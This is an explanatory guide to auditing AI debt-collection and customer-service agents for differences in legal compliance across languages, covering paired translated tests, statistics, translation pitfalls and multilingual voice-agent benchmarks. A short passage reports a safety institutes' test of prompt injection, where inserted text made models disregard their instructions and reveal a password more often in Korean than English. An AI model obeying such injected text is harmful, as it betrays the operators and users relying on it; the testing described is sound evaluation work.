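*V*(*A*(*T*(*x*))) = *V*(*A*(*x*))

Translating what the customer says should not change the legal verdict. The agent's words may differ, and some have to, since Regulation F requires the disclosure in the language of the call. More precisely, because the agent answers differently each time, its probability of failing the check should be the same in both languages.

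Comparing an agent's answers across languages can reveal unequal treatment even when nobody knows the right answer. No law specifies which repayment plan the agent should offer a customer who owes $1,240 and has lost her job. If the agent offers her a hardship plan in English but not in Tagalog, the auditor can investigate the difference without first deciding which plan it should have offered.

An agent can satisfy the relation by breaking the law in both languages, which is the weakness of this test. Scenarios that fail in both languages don't add to the language gap, but they should count toward both violation rates, and the company still has to fix them.

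### When the verdict should change

Sometimes the law depends on the language. In California, a lender whose agent negotiates a personal loan in Korean breaks state law if the lender supplies no translated contract, though the same negotiation in English is lawful. An auditor should list these expected differences before the test, so that a correctly recorded failure in Korean is not mistaken for a fault in the agent's Korean.

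The verdict on an answer can also depend on the country. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by national AI safety institutes of how well models refuse harmful requests. One prompt concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The copyright had expired there at the start of 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether a model would refuse to infringe it. A US auditor can avoid most such problems by keeping the location the same, for example by comparing a Tagalog speaker and an English speaker who are both in Texas.

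Politeness is harder to hold constant. Vij and colleagues found that models' refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejection, which would seem impolite. Customers also refuse indirectly. Where an English speaker says "No, I can't pay on Friday", a Tagalog speaker may say *susubukan ko po* ("I'll try", with the respectful word *po*) and mean no.

If the translator writes a blunt refusal, the test is clear but unlike many real calls. If the translator writes *susubukan ko po* ("I will try") and the agent records a promise to pay, the English verdict no longer settles whether the agent failed, because that depends on what a competent Tagalog-speaking collector would have understood. The general ban on deception raises the same difficulty. Regulators judge a statement from the viewpoint of the group that hears it, so an accurately translated sentence could mislead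 one language group and not another.

### Four explanations for a disagreement

When a scenario passes in English and fails in Tagalog, the cause may lie in the translated test, the agent, chance or the grader. Take the customer who wants no more calls at work:

| Cause | What might have happened | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Translated test | The translator added *muna*, which can mean "for now", and the agent stopped the calls for a month | Ask a Tagalog speaker who has not seen the English what the customer requested |
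| Agent | The agent said it would stop the calls but never changed the record | Read the transcript and the account record, then repeat the test |
| Chance | The agent makes this mistake on one call in five in either language | Run both versions several times |
| Grader | The agent stopped the calls, but the grader did not recognise its polite confirmation | Have a second Tagalog speaker grade the conversation |

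An agent's failure is evidence about the agent only if the test is sound, and even then the failure may be partly due to chance. In part of a later exercise by the safety institutes, two agents attempted the same computer security tasks ten times each (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). On one set of 79 tasks, one agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the tasks, and the other did so for 57%. Setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero doesn't fully solve this. Outputs still vary, for instance because of how the provider groups requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), the institutes' guide for outside evaluators.

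Running the English scenarios twice and comparing the results is a simple way to measure how much verdicts vary by chance. If 12 of 200 verdicts differ between the two English runs, then 12 differences between English and Tagalog could also be due to chance.

A grader, whether a person or a language model, can apply a check more strictly in one language than in another. In Vij and colleagues' exercise, a model gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection. The English reviewer found the answer too vague to be useful to a wrongdoer, but the French reviewer did not. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that an LLM judge's verdicts can also depend on the language of the grading instructions.

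### A worked example

Suppose the auditor runs 200 scenarios once in each language and applies one check to every conversation:

| | Tagalog passes | Tagalog fails |
|---|---|---|
| **English passes** | 166 | 20 |
| **English fails** | 4 | 10 |

The violation rate is 7% in English (14 of 200) and 15% in Tagalog (30 of 200), a language gap of 8 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can use **McNemar's test**, which uses only the 24 scenarios where the verdicts differ. If language made no difference, each of these scenarios would be as likely to have the violation in English as in Tagalog.

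The exact test gives the probability that 24 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 4. Of the 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible sequences of heads and tails, 12,951 contain four heads or fewer, which is a probability of about 0.0008. Doubling it to include splits at least as uneven in the other direction gives a *p*-value of about 0.0015, so chance is a poor explanation.

Native speakers then find that 8 of the 20 Tagalog failures came from mistranslated tests. Without those scenarios, the split is 12 to 4, the gap shrinks to about 4 points (8 of 192), and the *p*-value rises to about 0.08. The evidence of a language gap, which had looked strong, is now only suggestive.

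McNemar's test could not have revealed this, because it accounts only for chance variation, and a faulty translation produces a failure on every run. Repeating the same faulty tests would have made the wrong answer look more certain.

If the agent ignored valid requests from Tagalog speakers in the remaining 12 failed cases, it may have violated the law even if English speakers fare just as badly.

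Correcting the eight faulty scenarios and running them again is better than deleting them, because the agent may fail the corrected tests too. If the agent again fails five of them in Tagalog alone and passes the other three in both languages, the split becomes 17 to 4, with a *p*-value of about 0.007.

If reviewers look for mistranslations only among the 20 Tagalog failures, their corrections can only make the gap smaller. But a mistranslation can also produce a false pass, which favors the company. For example, if the translator leaves out the customer's dispute, the agent can pass without having to recognize a dispute. Reviewers should also check the four English failures and at least a random sample of the 176 scenarios where the verdicts agreed, ideally without knowing which group each scenario comes from.

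### The safety institutes' joint exercises

The largest public attempts at this kind of testing come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government institutes formed in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led before its first meeting. Two larger exercises followed in 2025. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published pages on them, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* in February 2025 and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* in July 2025.

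| | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Languages besides English | Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
| What the models did | Answered single prompts | Carried out tasks with simulated tools |
| Risks | Privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, attempts to bypass safeguards | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information |
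| Translated material | More than 6,000 prompts | 156 tasks and 132 tools per language |
| Models tested | Two | Two |
| Grading | People and one LLM judge | People and two LLM judges |
| Average safe results | 85% and 74% | 46% and 23% |

Neither exercise tested consumer protection law, and the models are old. The multilingual exercise used Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both from 2024. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a current debt collection agent would behave. The teams' lessons about translated tests are more useful.

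#### What the paired results showed

In the multilingual exercise, safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though every language scored within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. The French and English results differed by only about one point overall, but both models did 8 to 10 points better in English at resisting attempts to override their instructions, and 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of questions about private information. An auditor who combined all checks into one score could miss these gaps because they run in opposite directions and offset each other.

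The Korean team's results resemble the worked example. The team tested prompt injection, in which someone inserts text designed to make a model disregard its instructions, for instance to reveal a password. In 127 cases, the attack succeeded in only one language because the model answered differently in the other. That language was Korean in 98 cases and English in 29. The cases may overlap somewhat because both models faced the same prompts, but chance is still a very unlikely explanation for this split.

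The Korean team separately counted 19 cases where differences in evaluation made the attack seem to work only in Korean. In one, the evaluation did not treat "4ever" as equivalent to "F0r3v3r". Adding those 19 to the 98 would have exaggerated the gap.

Across the whole exercise, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages reflected real differences in what the models wrote, rather than differences between human reviewers. This is encouraging about the reviewers, but the translations could still have caused some of the differences in the models' answers by changing the meaning of the prompts.

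#### Why tools are hard to translate

An agent's tools also contain text, and a translator has to decide which parts to change. The teams in the agent exercise tried to follow the coding habits of programmers who speak each language. For example, Farsi-speaking programmers usually write tool names in English, so the Canadian team kept those names and translated the tools' inputs and outputs.

Keeping the translated tasks and tools consistent was difficult. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, which made the tool fail. In one Hindi task, an agent translated the names it had received into English before looking them up, so the exact match failed. The other agent kept the Hindi names and succeeded. Seah and colleagues could not test every translated function and acknowledge that uneven translation made the safety results less reliable.

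A debt collector's audit can avoid some of this by leaving the company's real tools unchanged, since the aim is to test the agent as customers encounter it. The Hindi failure would then be a real finding about the agent, because a customer may spell her name in one script while the account record has it in another.

#### Agents that were safe because they failed

One of the agents scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian team attributed this to incompetence, because the agents often failed to use the Farsi tools and so could not finish the harmful actions they had begun. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it. Similarly, in the multilingual exercise, a model passed a test in French only because it had misunderstood the instruction.

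The same thing can happen in debt collection. An agent that cannot find a Vietnamese speaker's account will never quote her a wrong balance, so it passes the check on amounts. As with disputes, the auditor should calculate the violation rate only from conversations where the agent had a chance to break the rule.

Both exercises based their main results on a single run per language. With 156 tasks, a difference of 2 percentage points is about three tasks, so Seah and colleagues put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures. The network's 2026 guide recommends running several trials per item and reading the transcripts, especially those of failed runs. It does not cover agents or how to build new tests. Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network will give agents particular attention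 next.

### Errors that look like language gaps

Faulty translations have misled researchers even on widely used tests. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found a consistent performance gap between languages on a standard set of mathematics problems. The gap mostly disappeared after they corrected for several translation errors in the problems and for details of how the answers were evaluated.

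Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more generally in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*. Translation errors were associated with lower accuracy even after the researchers controlled for whether the model had solved the English version and whether the English original was faulty.

One defective item can badly distort the results of a small test. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a Chinese problem whose reference answer did not follow from the Chinese text. A reviewer concluded that the model had correctly solved the problem as written. In one round, a defective item accounted for scores of zero in both Chinese and Bengali. An automatic comparison of the numbers in the two versions caught only some of the defects.

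Mistranslations are easier to notice in mathematics, because they often lead to a plainly wrong answer. In a debt collection call, the agent's response to a mistranslated request may look sensible. For example, if a customer says *muna* and the agent stops calling for a month, the agent has done what the customer seemed to want.

Auditors can end up testing in the wrong language. The Canadian team found that machine translation into Cantonese often drifted into Mandarin and mixed in simplified characters, so a native speaker had to edit it heavily. An American auditor who orders a "Chinese" translation without specifying Cantonese or Mandarin could run into the same problem. Speakers of the two languages can often read the same formal text, but a voice agent has to handle each language as it is spoken.

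#### What back-translation misses

A common way to check a translation is **back-translation**. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the Tagalog back into English, and the auditor compares the two English texts. A lawyer who knows no Tagalog can then notice a missing sentence, a wrong amount or a lost "not". Back-translation is cheap, particularly with machine translation, and worth doing.

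But a good match can hide several kinds of error:

- **The errors cancel out.** A careless translator turns "final demand" into *demanda final*, which suggests a lawsuit in Spanish. A second careless translator turns it back into "final demand", and the lawyer sees nothing wrong.
- **English lacks the distinction.** Spanish *tú* and *usted* both come back as "you", so the English text gives no sign that the caller was too familiar. The Tagalog *po* usually disappears altogether.
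- **The second translator repairs the text.** People and language models tend to write sensible English even when the sentence in front of them is awkward or ambiguous. The second translator may take *muna* for mere politeness and leave it out.
- **Literal translations score best.** A word-for-word version is the easiest to turn back into the original English, although it may be the least natural.

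A bad match is therefore worth investigating, but a translation can still be wrong when the match is good. A stronger check is to give the Tagalog scenario to a native speaker who has not seen the English and ask what the customer wants, how much she thinks she owes and how long her request should last. If the speaker answers the last question with "until she's less busy", the auditor has found the problem with *muna*.

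### Translated customers are too easy to understand

Translation errors tend to make an agent look worse than it is, while a smooth translation can make it look better. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found that models were 4.1 points less accurate in other languages than in English when tested on human translations, but only 0.6 points less accurate on translations that the researchers had made with a language model.

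The human and machine translations covered different tasks and languages, so that comparison alone is weak evidence, but the pattern also appeared within individual tests. On one test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, scores fell by 2.0 to 8.7 points in the four languages translated by humans. They fell by at most 1.5 points in the nine translated by a language model, even though those included Swahili and Thai. The researchers also had 25 models answer the same questions in English, in human translation and in machine translation, and concluded that the translations accounted for part of the measured loss.

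Agents may show a smaller language gap on machine-translated tests because a language model's translation stays close to the English, which makes it easier for other models to follow. An auditor who translates every scenario with a language model might therefore report almost no gap while real customers face a considerable one. The safest conclusion from a small gap on these tests is that the agent handles translated English well.

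Written translation is also more formal than speech. The Canadian team translated its prompts into formal Farsi but noted that native speakers might use informal Farsi, which is very different, with a chatbot. A literal Tagalog version of "$1,240" is *isang libo, dalawang daan at apatnapung dolyar*, but many Tagalog speakers in the United States would say the amount in English. A caller who recites the long version is testing a situation that may rarely arise.

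#### When customers mix languages

**Code-switching** is the use of two languages in one conversation or sentence. A Tagalog speaker might tell a collector *nag-file na po ako ng dispute last month* ("I already filed a dispute last month"), where *file* has a Tagalog prefix and *dispute* and *last month* are in English. A translator told to write Tagalog would probably remove the mixture, and the test would then leave out an ordinary way of speaking.

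The evidence on how well agents cope is mixed. In Seah and colleagues' exercise, agents mostly understood combinations of Hindi and English. One agent matched the Hindi spelling of "retail agent" to the English term its tool needed, then restored the Hindi in its answer. Tools that required an exact match did worse. In Farsi, mixing right-to-left script with English words caused display problems and made the tests harder for people to check.

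Some of the language mixing in these exercises was an unintended result of the translation rules. The multilingual exercise told translators to leave names such as "Jane Smith" and uncertain technical terms in English. This kept the versions comparable but produced Farsi sentences with English names. Vij and colleagues concluded that names and places may need adapting to each culture. An audit should mix languages where customers do, and native speakers should write the mixed sentences, because replacing random words with English ones would produce unnatural sentences.

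The auditor can run the same scenario in English, in Tagalog and in a mix of the two. If the agent fails only on the mixed version, the problem is probably switching between languages rather than Tagalog itself.

The auditor should record the language of the agent's reply before grading anything else. The two models in the multilingual exercise seldom answered Cantonese prompts fully in Cantonese, which was not listed as a supported language for either. One replied entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. In a debt collection call, the customer might not understand a reply in the wrong language, and the switch would also change which language the required disclosure has to be in.

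### Translated or natively written scenarios

Scenarios written by native speakers avoid most of these problems. Someone who has taken collection calls in Tagalog knows how customers politely put off a payment, which English words they keep and what they worry about. A writer from the community may also think of situations that an English-speaking compliance officer would not, such as a daughter who answers for her elderly mother and interprets.

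Such scenarios have no English counterpart, which makes results hard to compare across languages. If the agent fails 15% of the Tagalog scenarios and 7% of a separate English set, the Tagalog writers may simply have made their customers more difficult. Vij and colleagues would ideally rewrite prompts for each language and culture, but add that even rewritten prompts are hard to make equivalent.

Localisation is a compromise that keeps the task and changes the details around it. The Hindi team in the agent exercise replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money and some international bank account numbers with India's UPI payment system, though not all the substitutes were exact equivalents. Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues went further in *τ-Multilingual* (2026), where native speakers wrote the callers' personalities and speech habits while the underlying tasks stayed the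 same.

A US auditor has less freedom to adapt the facts, because the customer still lives in the United States and owes dollars under American law. The auditor can change the names, forms of address and manner of speaking, but should keep the amount, the dates and the legal request the same.

An auditor could also vary the direction of translation by writing half the scenarios in English and half in Tagalog, then translating each half into the other language. Every scenario would still exist in both languages, and neither language would always have the more natural version. If the gap between the languages is much larger for scenarios first written in Tagalog, those first written in English were probably too easy.

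For most audits, it makes sense to measure the gap with localised pairs and keep a smaller set of natively written scenarios to find failures nobody predicted. When one of these scenarios exposes a failure, such as the agent discussing the mother's debt with her daughter before confirming who is speaking, the auditor can write an English counterpart to check whether English-speaking families have the same problem.

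## How much worse agents do in some languages

How much worse agents perform than in English depends on the language and the task. In tests published in 2026, voice agents completed about as many customer service calls in Spanish as in English, but far fewer in Korean. For many African languages, even the best open speech recognition software gets about a third of the words wrong. No published study appears to have compared how often agents break consumer protection law in different languages, so auditors have to infer the legal risk from other kinds of tests.

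### What counts as a gap

The **language gap** is the difference between two languages' violation rates, or success rates, on matched tests. If *v* is the violation rate, the gap for Korean is *v*(Korean) − *v*(English). For success rates, the Korean rate is subtracted from the English rate, so a positive gap always means a worse result in Korean. Whether a gap is itself unlawful depends largely on state law and the type of credit.

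*IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow simple instructions, such as using a certain word or writing a set number of paragraphs. GPT-5 followed 95.0% of the English prompts and an average of 88.9% in 14 Indian languages. That is a gap of 6.1 points, but the failure rate was more than twice as high in the Indian languages, at 11.1% compared with 5.0% in English. An audit report should give both failure rates as well as the gap, because the gap alone can make the difference look small.

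Some researchers measure the gap between a model's scores in its best and worst languages instead of comparing each language with English. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) did this for English, Spanish and French. One open model, Aya Expanse 32B, had an average gap of 6 points on fixed sets of questions but 26 points on following instructions. A model that answers questions about equally well in three languages may still be much worse at following instructions in one of them.

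### How one error travels through a call

Suppose a customer named Minji Lee phones her lender in Korean to ask it to stop calling her at work. Koreans say the family name first and pronounce Lee as "ee", so she introduces herself as *I Minji*.

**Speech recognition** has to catch the name. If the software loses the last syllable, it writes *imin*, the Korean word for immigration. Researchers usually score such software by its **word error rate**:

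WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words and *N* the number of words the person said. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds many words. Every word counts equally, so the rate can be low even when the software misses a surname or a "not". Unusual words tend to be harder to recognise. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes a medical phone agent, general Arabic recognisers often have error rates above 30% on the names of medicines. The names of creditors could well cause similar trouble.

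**The language model** then reads Ms. Lee's request in Korean, alongside instructions and account notes in English, and has to answer in Korean. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) tested 20 models on similar mixtures of English, Spanish and Chinese. The models succeeded 83% of the time when everything was in one language and 80% when only the instructions were in another. When only the answer had to be in another language, success fell to 69%. English instructions may therefore do little harm in a Spanish conversation, but explaining an English record in Spanish is riskier.

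The account lookup needs "Minji" in the first-name field and "Lee" in the last-name field. The agent may enter the names in the order it heard them, surname first, spell the surname "Yi", or search in Korean script. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that choose the right tool but fill in a value in the wrong language, so the search finds nothing even though the value has the right meaning. Further training on correct examples substantially reduced the problem, so it is probably more a gap in training than a fixed limit of the technology.

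**Speech synthesis** reads the answer aloud. Korean uses one set of number words for the hour and another for the minutes, so a voice can get even "3:30" wrong. *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) found that numbers, names and words from a second language caused more trouble than long sentences. The researchers scored the voices with speech recognition software, which made mistakes of its own. Sometimes a voice said a number correctly, but the software wrote it in digits, which counted as an error.

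Small losses at each step add up. If four steps each work 95% of the time in English and 90% in Korean, and the failures are independent, all four succeed on 81.5% of English calls and 65.6% of Korean ones, a gap of about 16 points.

Agents also fail more often when they have to collect several details. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tested how voice agents capture names, dates and phone numbers. Agents got 75% of individual details right but passed only 53% of calls that involved three details. Extra software to guide the agent raised success on easy details from 64% to 87%, and on hard ones from 44% to 71%.

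### Six languages by phone

The most detailed evidence on voice agents comes from τ-Multilingual, Ray and colleagues' September 2026 benchmark, for which native speakers wrote the callers' speech habits. It has 50 tasks for each of the three companies in τ²-bench (an airline, a shop and a phone company) and measures success in much the same way. Each task exists in English, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin, for a total of 900 versions. Five voice configurations attempted each version once, making 4,500 calls.

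Two configurations used OpenAI's GPT voice model, one with little reasoning before each reply and one with a lot. Another two used Google's Gemini with the same difference in reasoning, and the fifth used xAI's Grok. One AI model wrote the caller's lines and another spoke them.

| Language | Calls completed, compared with English | Interaction score, compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Within 3.2 points | 4.6 points lower |
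| Portuguese | Within 3.2 points | 3.7 points lower |
| Hindi | Within 3.2 points | 3.1 points lower |
| Korean | 14.7 points lower | 12.6 points lower |
| Mandarin | 8.4 points lower | 11.8 points lower |

The interaction score falls when an agent stays silent, interrupts, reacts to sounds not meant for it, talks for more than 45 seconds without stopping, or misuses a tool. All five declines in that score were statistically significant. A Spanish speaker may therefore be as likely as an English speaker to get the task done but have a somewhat worse conversation.

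Ray and colleagues left Grok out of their formal test of completion rates and gave the other configurations a second attempt at each task. The losses were larger in this test: 18.8 points for Korean (95% confidence interval 14.8 to 23.3) and 9.5 for Mandarin (6.0 to 13.4). The differences for the other three languages were not significant. Grok completed the most calls in every language, 75% on average, and its best and worst languages were only 8.7 points apart. But its calls averaged almost 25 minutes, compared with 12 to 14 for the others, and few people would stay on the phone with a debt collector that long.

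Handling speech seems to cause most of the problem in Korean. When Ray and colleagues ran the same Korean tasks as text and by voice, text agents completed 82% and voice agents 41%. The text agents used different models, so speech may not account for the whole difference. Still, a company whose voice agent is failing in Korean could reasonably offer a chat agent while it looks for the cause.

#### Finding the customer's record

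Much of the loss in Korean and Mandarin came from failures to identify the caller. The GPT and Gemini agents found the exact record in 81% to 85% of English calls, depending on the configuration, compared with 60% to 74% of Mandarin calls and 26% to 56% of Korean calls. Callers gave their family name first, as is customary in both languages, and the agents often searched for it as a first name. Some Mandarin searches failed even when the caller had spelled the name correctly in Latin letters.

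Neither of two possible fixes helped in every language. On the phone company's tasks, Korean callers who gave a phone number did slightly better than those who gave a name and date of birth (35% of tasks completed against 32%), but Mandarin callers did worse (34% against 41%). When names were stored in the customer's own script, GPT completed five more of 30 Mandarin tasks but eight fewer of 30 Hindi tasks, and Gemini's results did not change. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a fix for one language needs testing before a company applies it to another.

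Reviewers examined 180 calls, 104 of which had failed, and attributed only 5 of the failures to the software that simulated the callers.

A debt collector's outgoing call should be easier for the agent. The account is already open when the call is made, so the agent has to match what it hears against one name rather than search the whole database. The Korean figures are a better guide to what may happen when customers phone in to dispute a debt or ask for a repayment plan.

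#### Silence, interruptions and awkward wording

Agents failed to respond properly at some point in 46% of Korean calls, compared with 28% of English ones. In Mandarin, the more distinctive problem was interruption, which occurred in 91% of calls, compared with 78% in English. In every language tested, the agent reacted to a sound that needed no reply, such as "mm-hm", in 87% to 94% of calls. An auditor who checked only Korean calls for this fault could mistake it for a problem specific to Korean.

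Native speakers and an LLM judge also rated 30% to 43% of the agents' utterances as unnatural, depending on the configuration. The speakers labelled a sample, and the judge, which agreed well with them, graded the rest. Korean agents read out the names of software tools, such as "check_sim_status", and left out the verb forms that show respect. One Portuguese agent said *nenhum voo ainda foi voado*, "no flight has yet been flown". Hindi agents with female voices used masculine forms for themselves in half of the calls, partly because the researchers had accidentally left the agent's gender out of its instructions.

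#### Spoken numbers, dates and currency

A second LLM judge compared the audio of 72,164 utterances with their text and found a significant error in a number, date or currency in 1,094 of them (1.5%). The rate must be higher among utterances that contain an amount or a date, since many utterances contain neither.

These errors seem to depend more on the supplier than on the language. About 80% of Grok's utterances were free of significant audible errors of any kind, compared with 91% to 94% for the other configurations. The simulated caller read the agent's text instead of hearing its voice, so a misspoken amount could not cause a call to fail. Real customers hear only the voice, so completion rates measured this way may be too high.

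#### What this could mean for a legal duty

τ-Multilingual tested no required disclosure. It measured whether agents found the right record, but not whether they kept a debt private until they knew who was on the line. Each of its failures could still cause a legal problem on a collection call, and the table gives examples for an auditor to look for.

| Failure | Possible effect on a required disclosure | Possible effect on an identity check |
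|---|---|---|
| Late or missing reply | The customer hangs up before hearing it | She repeats her name, hears nothing and gives up |
| Talking over the customer | The agent misses her saying that she doesn't understand | The agent loses part of her name or date of birth |
| Reacting to "mm-hm" | The agent stops halfway and moves on | The agent takes *ne*, which can mean "yes" or only "I'm listening", as confirmation of who she is |
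| Searching for the wrong name | The agent describes someone else's debt | The agent turns away the right person or opens another customer's record |
| Unnatural wording | She takes the call for a scam and stops listening | She refuses to give her date of birth |
| Wrong number or date | She hears the wrong amount, or the wrong deadline for a dispute | The agent reads back the wrong date of birth and she says "no" |

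The most serious of these is probably opening another customer's record, because it can let a stranger learn about that customer's debt. A search that finds nothing does less legal harm by itself, but it can leave a customer unable to register a dispute.

### Languages with less data

A **low-resource language** has little text or recorded speech for training and testing AI systems. None of the six languages in τ-Multilingual is low-resource, and they don't include Tagalog or Vietnamese. The evidence on less-resourced languages comes from separate studies of speech recognition, instructions and tools.

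#### Speech recognition

*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 openly available speech recognisers on 39 African languages. The best typically got 32% to 34% of the words wrong but only about 10% of the letters, so many of the wrong words were nearly right. A language model can often guess the intended word in such cases, though it is less likely to guess a surname. The choice of recogniser also mattered a great deal, since the one in twelfth place got 96% of the words wrong.

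Extra training doesn't always make speech recognition usable in a language. In *Nufo*, Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026) trained existing recognisers further on Ewe, a West African language with millions of speakers, and the best still got 38% of the words wrong. For Bambara, spoken mainly in Mali, the best system in *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) got 47.5% wrong. According to that paper, commercial systems in well-resourced languages typically get 5% to 15% wrong, and the recordings it used were easier to recognise than phone calls.

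Speech recognition is worse in some languages mainly because too few recordings exist. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that many languages lack the hundreds or thousands of hours of transcribed speech that good recognition needs. Results from African languages are a good reason to test recognition before anything else in languages such as Haitian Creole and Hmong, although they don't show how well an American debt collector's agent would recognize either one.

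People who speak a dialect of a major language can face a similar problem. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current dictation systems and found that they got 0.5% to 4.3% of characters wrong in standard Arabic recorded in Egypt, but 11% to 27% in Saudi Arabic. Some of those errors may only be different spellings of the right word.

An accent can also cause software to misidentify the language a caller is speaking. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, identified the language correctly every time for Midwestern English but only 61% of the time for Malaysian-accented English. A bilingual customer who chooses English might therefore get a reply in another language. An audit that uses a single standard accent per language would not reveal this.

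#### Following instructions

In Jayakumar and colleagues' results on Indian languages, models were good at avoiding forbidden words but much worse at including required ones. If the same holds for compliance, an agent working in a less-resourced language would be more likely to leave out part of a disclosure than to make a forbidden threat. The comparison is loose, because the test looked for exact words and a disclosure can use any wording with the right meaning.

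The gap was much wider for smaller models. GPT-5 mini fell from 91.9% in English to an average of 79.8% in the Indian languages. Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model small enough to run on one chip, fell from 81.6% to 38.2%. Using a small model, as the clients in the Thai debt collection study had to, may therefore make an agent much worse for speakers of Odia or Assamese but only slightly worse for English speakers.

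#### Using tools

*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla et al., 2025) tested voice agents on more than 6,000 spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. An agent had to choose the right tool and fill in its details, such as the destination for a taxi. The best system filled in the details correctly for 60.6% of English requests and 39.2% of those in Indian languages. The English set contained some requests that the Indian-language set lacked, so this is not a matched comparison.

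The researchers also measured how much of the loss came from speech recognition. They gave one language model, Gemma 3 27B, three transcripts of each request in the five languages other than Hindi. On the simplest tasks, it filled in 80% of requests correctly from a perfect transcript, 41% from Whisper's transcript and 63% from the transcript of a recogniser made for Indian languages. Switching from Whisper to the Indian-language recogniser thus recovered more than half of the loss. The percentages are out of date, because the models are small by current standards and the study left out commercial voice assistants. An auditor can still use the method by replaying failed calls with a corrected transcript to see whether the agent then succeeds.

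Larger and newer models also do worse in low-resource languages, even in text-only tests. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 699 tasks in 23 languages. The tasks included bookings, shopping and customer service. The high-resource languages included Spanish and Chinese, the medium-resource languages Vietnamese and Korean, and the low-resource languages Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

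| Model | High-resource languages | Medium | Low-resource | Gap, high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 43.9% | 36.8% | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 42.4% | 36.4% | 9.5 points |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8% | 42.9% | 40.1% | 5.7 points |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2% | 48.0% | 44.7% | 6.5 points |

On one set of tasks, agents' failures in Thai and Tamil involved misused tools or pointless repetition more often than their failures in English did. Agents also switched out of the customer's language more often in low-resource languages, and 91% of switches were to English. Many of these switches were short remarks before using a tool, such as "Let me check the weather now", which would do little harm on a collection call.

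Part of the gap may come from the quality of the test's translations, which scored 4.28 out of 5 in the high-resource languages and 3.91 in the low-resource ones. The lower score came from a language model rather than a person.

Text in low-resource languages also costs more to process. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, and words in less common scripts usually break into more of them. On the same tasks, agents read 1.7 to 2.1 times as many tokens in the low-resource languages as in English. A company that pays by the token therefore has a reason to give customers who use those languages a cheaper model, which could widen the performance gap.

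### No direct measurement of legal compliance by language

Three studies come close to measuring how compliance differs by language, but none does. *CXBench* (2026) has 120 customer service tasks based on explicit regulatory requirements, including some from the CFPB. In its opening example, two agents file the same bank dispute, but only one gives the required notice. This is the right kind of check, but the benchmark is designed to compare agents, not languages. *FinGuard* (2026) detects breaches of financial regulation, but only in Chinese. *BabelSafe* (2026) draws its rules from regional regulations and covers 13 language settings, but it tests filters for unsafe content, not customer service agents.

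*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) examines whether an agent in a place such as a bank lobby makes the same commitments in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. This is close to what an audit would check, except that the standard is the institution's own policy rather than consumer protection law.

The study with the best numbers also measures agents against company policy. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated τ²-bench into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino (which is based on Tagalog) and tested text agents on it, changing one part of the setting at a time. Average success was 62% in English and 61% when only the conversation was in the other language. It fell to 51% when the company's policies, tools and records were in that language too. An American lender whose systems are all in English would be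 changing only the conversation, so its chat agent might do almost as well in Vietnamese as in English.

Nguyen and colleagues also had an LLM judge sort the agents' mistakes. The two most common were missing a required action and breaking a guideline. When everything was in the local language, each occurred about 6 times per 100 agent turns, roughly 1.3 times the English rate. This is the nearest available estimate of a compliance gap, but it needs caution because the simulated customers also made more serious errors in the other languages. The published results also come from translations without the 2,894 corrections that native speakers had approved.

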